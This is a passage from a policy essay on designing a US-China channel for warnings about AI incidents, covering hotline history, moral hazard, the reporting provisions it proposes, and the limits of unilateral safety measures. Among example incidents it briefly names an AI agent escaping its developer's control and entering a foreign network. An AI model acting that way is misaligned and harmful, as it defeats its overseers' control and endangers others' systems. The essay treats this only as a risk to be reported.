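Suppose Washington offers to exchange prompt warnings about AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent proposed something close to this in New York, where he called for more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers." A suspicious Chinese official could conclude that a country boasting about its lead was asking for China's secrets.

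Beijing has accepted a channel in principle, but the details are unsettled. Disputes over military hotlines suggest what it might object to. Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer*, say the Chinese military sees American proposals for new channels as an excuse for provocative activities near China. Beijing could similarly claim that Americans want an AI hotline so they can take more risks with AI.

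The charge has some logic, because a channel that makes AI safer to use could also encourage riskier use. Suppose each risky use of AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a crisis, and the channel cuts this to 5 percent. If the United States then uses AI in risky ways twice as often, China is no safer. Nuclear locks can create the same problem by encouraging their owner to keep more weapons ready.

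Americans worry instead that nobody in China will answer. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Chinese didn't answer calls for 24 hours. Morris and Marcrum explain that Chinese officers can't speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until party leaders have approved what they will say. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that China has repeatedly avoided using its hotline with the Philippines, although it agreed to set one up with Vietnam. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Beijing values negotiating such channels as a way to improve relations.

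Some crisis calls do get through. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) cites reports that in 2020 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States wasn't planning a surprise attack. Most crisis calls are secret, so the failures we know about may not be typical.

Washington could revise its offer to answer both sides' worries:

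- The text would say that a warning doesn't excuse an incident, and that the country whose AI caused it must take part in a review afterward. This would weaken the charge that the channel is a license for recklessness.
- Both governments would choose a short list of incidents to report, such as an AI agent that escapes its developer's control and enters a foreign network. Suppose developers in one country have 100 incidents a year and only 5 affect anyone abroad. Reporting all 100 would bury the important ones and give the rival a catalog of the developers' weaknesses.
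- Each warning would describe which systems were in danger and how to protect them, but not how the AI model worked.
- The United States would go first, with a full account of the Hugging Face break-in. Xiao says that an open Chinese model from the company Z.ai helped contain it, so the report could credit China with helping.
- Named officials would exchange routine messages, and could send a basic warning in an agreed format without waiting for their leaders' approval.

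Some of these provisions resemble those in Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which proposes shared definitions, routine information sharing, notification procedures and reviews after incidents. They model their dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a forum for discussing dangerous encounters between the two militaries. They say it shows that such forums can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But it is one of the forums that Beijing suspended in 2022, and Wuthnow says that participants often spent its meetings discussing each other's misdeeds. The agreement is therefore a reasonable model for calm periods but risky to rely on in a crisis.

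Beijing would still have a good reason not to report accidents under the revised offer, because a later Congress could use Chinese reports to justify new sanctions. A Chinese official would have to weigh that risk against the chance that the Americans would find out anyway.

### What a better design can't fix

Modest offers may leave the most dangerous behavior unchanged. Suppose two rival countries can each delay a powerful model for more testing, and each delay spares both countries 3 units of harm. A country that delays alone also loses 4 units of ground to its rival, so it ends up 1 unit worse off and won't delay. If both delay, neither loses ground and each is 6 units better off. But each would be 7 units better off if its rival delayed alone, because it would avoid 3 units of harm and gain 4 units of ground.

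Under safety in parallel, each government acts on its own interests whatever the other does, so the approach can't solve this problem. It works for precautions worth taking alone, such as fixing a model that leaks dangerous information, but getting both countries to delay would require an agreement that each could verify. Sheehan accepts that his approach may be insufficient, and treats binding agreements as a possible bonus. The Center for American Progress is right that Washington should start discussing such agreements before it needs one, though its proposals don't explain how to verify a slowdown.

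Chips are another difficulty, because leaving them off the agenda won't change the mind of a Chinese official who thinks the United States is holding his country back. Sheehan thinks Washington should walk away if Beijing wants only concessions on chips, since a government that improves safety only as a favor will do it badly. That is a good argument against trading chips for safety promises, but it doesn't reduce the grievance. The September agreement shows that the two sides can set chips aside when the offer is small. They couldn't do so if they were negotiating a limit on computing power, because that would be an agreement about chips.

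Other critics fear that any reassurance will invite China to take advantage. McGuire would rather apply "maximum pressure." R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes any enforceable limits on American AI companies, because other countries could use the limits to catch up. It warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. But other countries could check the naval limits from outside, while the biological weapons treaty had no inspectors. The comparison is therefore a good reason to reject limits that nobody can check, but a weaker reason to reject all limits.

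A sender can reduce the danger of exploitation by offering things it would want its rival to take. The Center for American Progress argues that publishing American research on controlling AI could be worthwhile even if China published nothing in return, because safer Chinese models would benefit Americans too, especially those who download them. The same research might make Chinese models more useful to the Chinese military, so officials would have to decide case by case what to publish.
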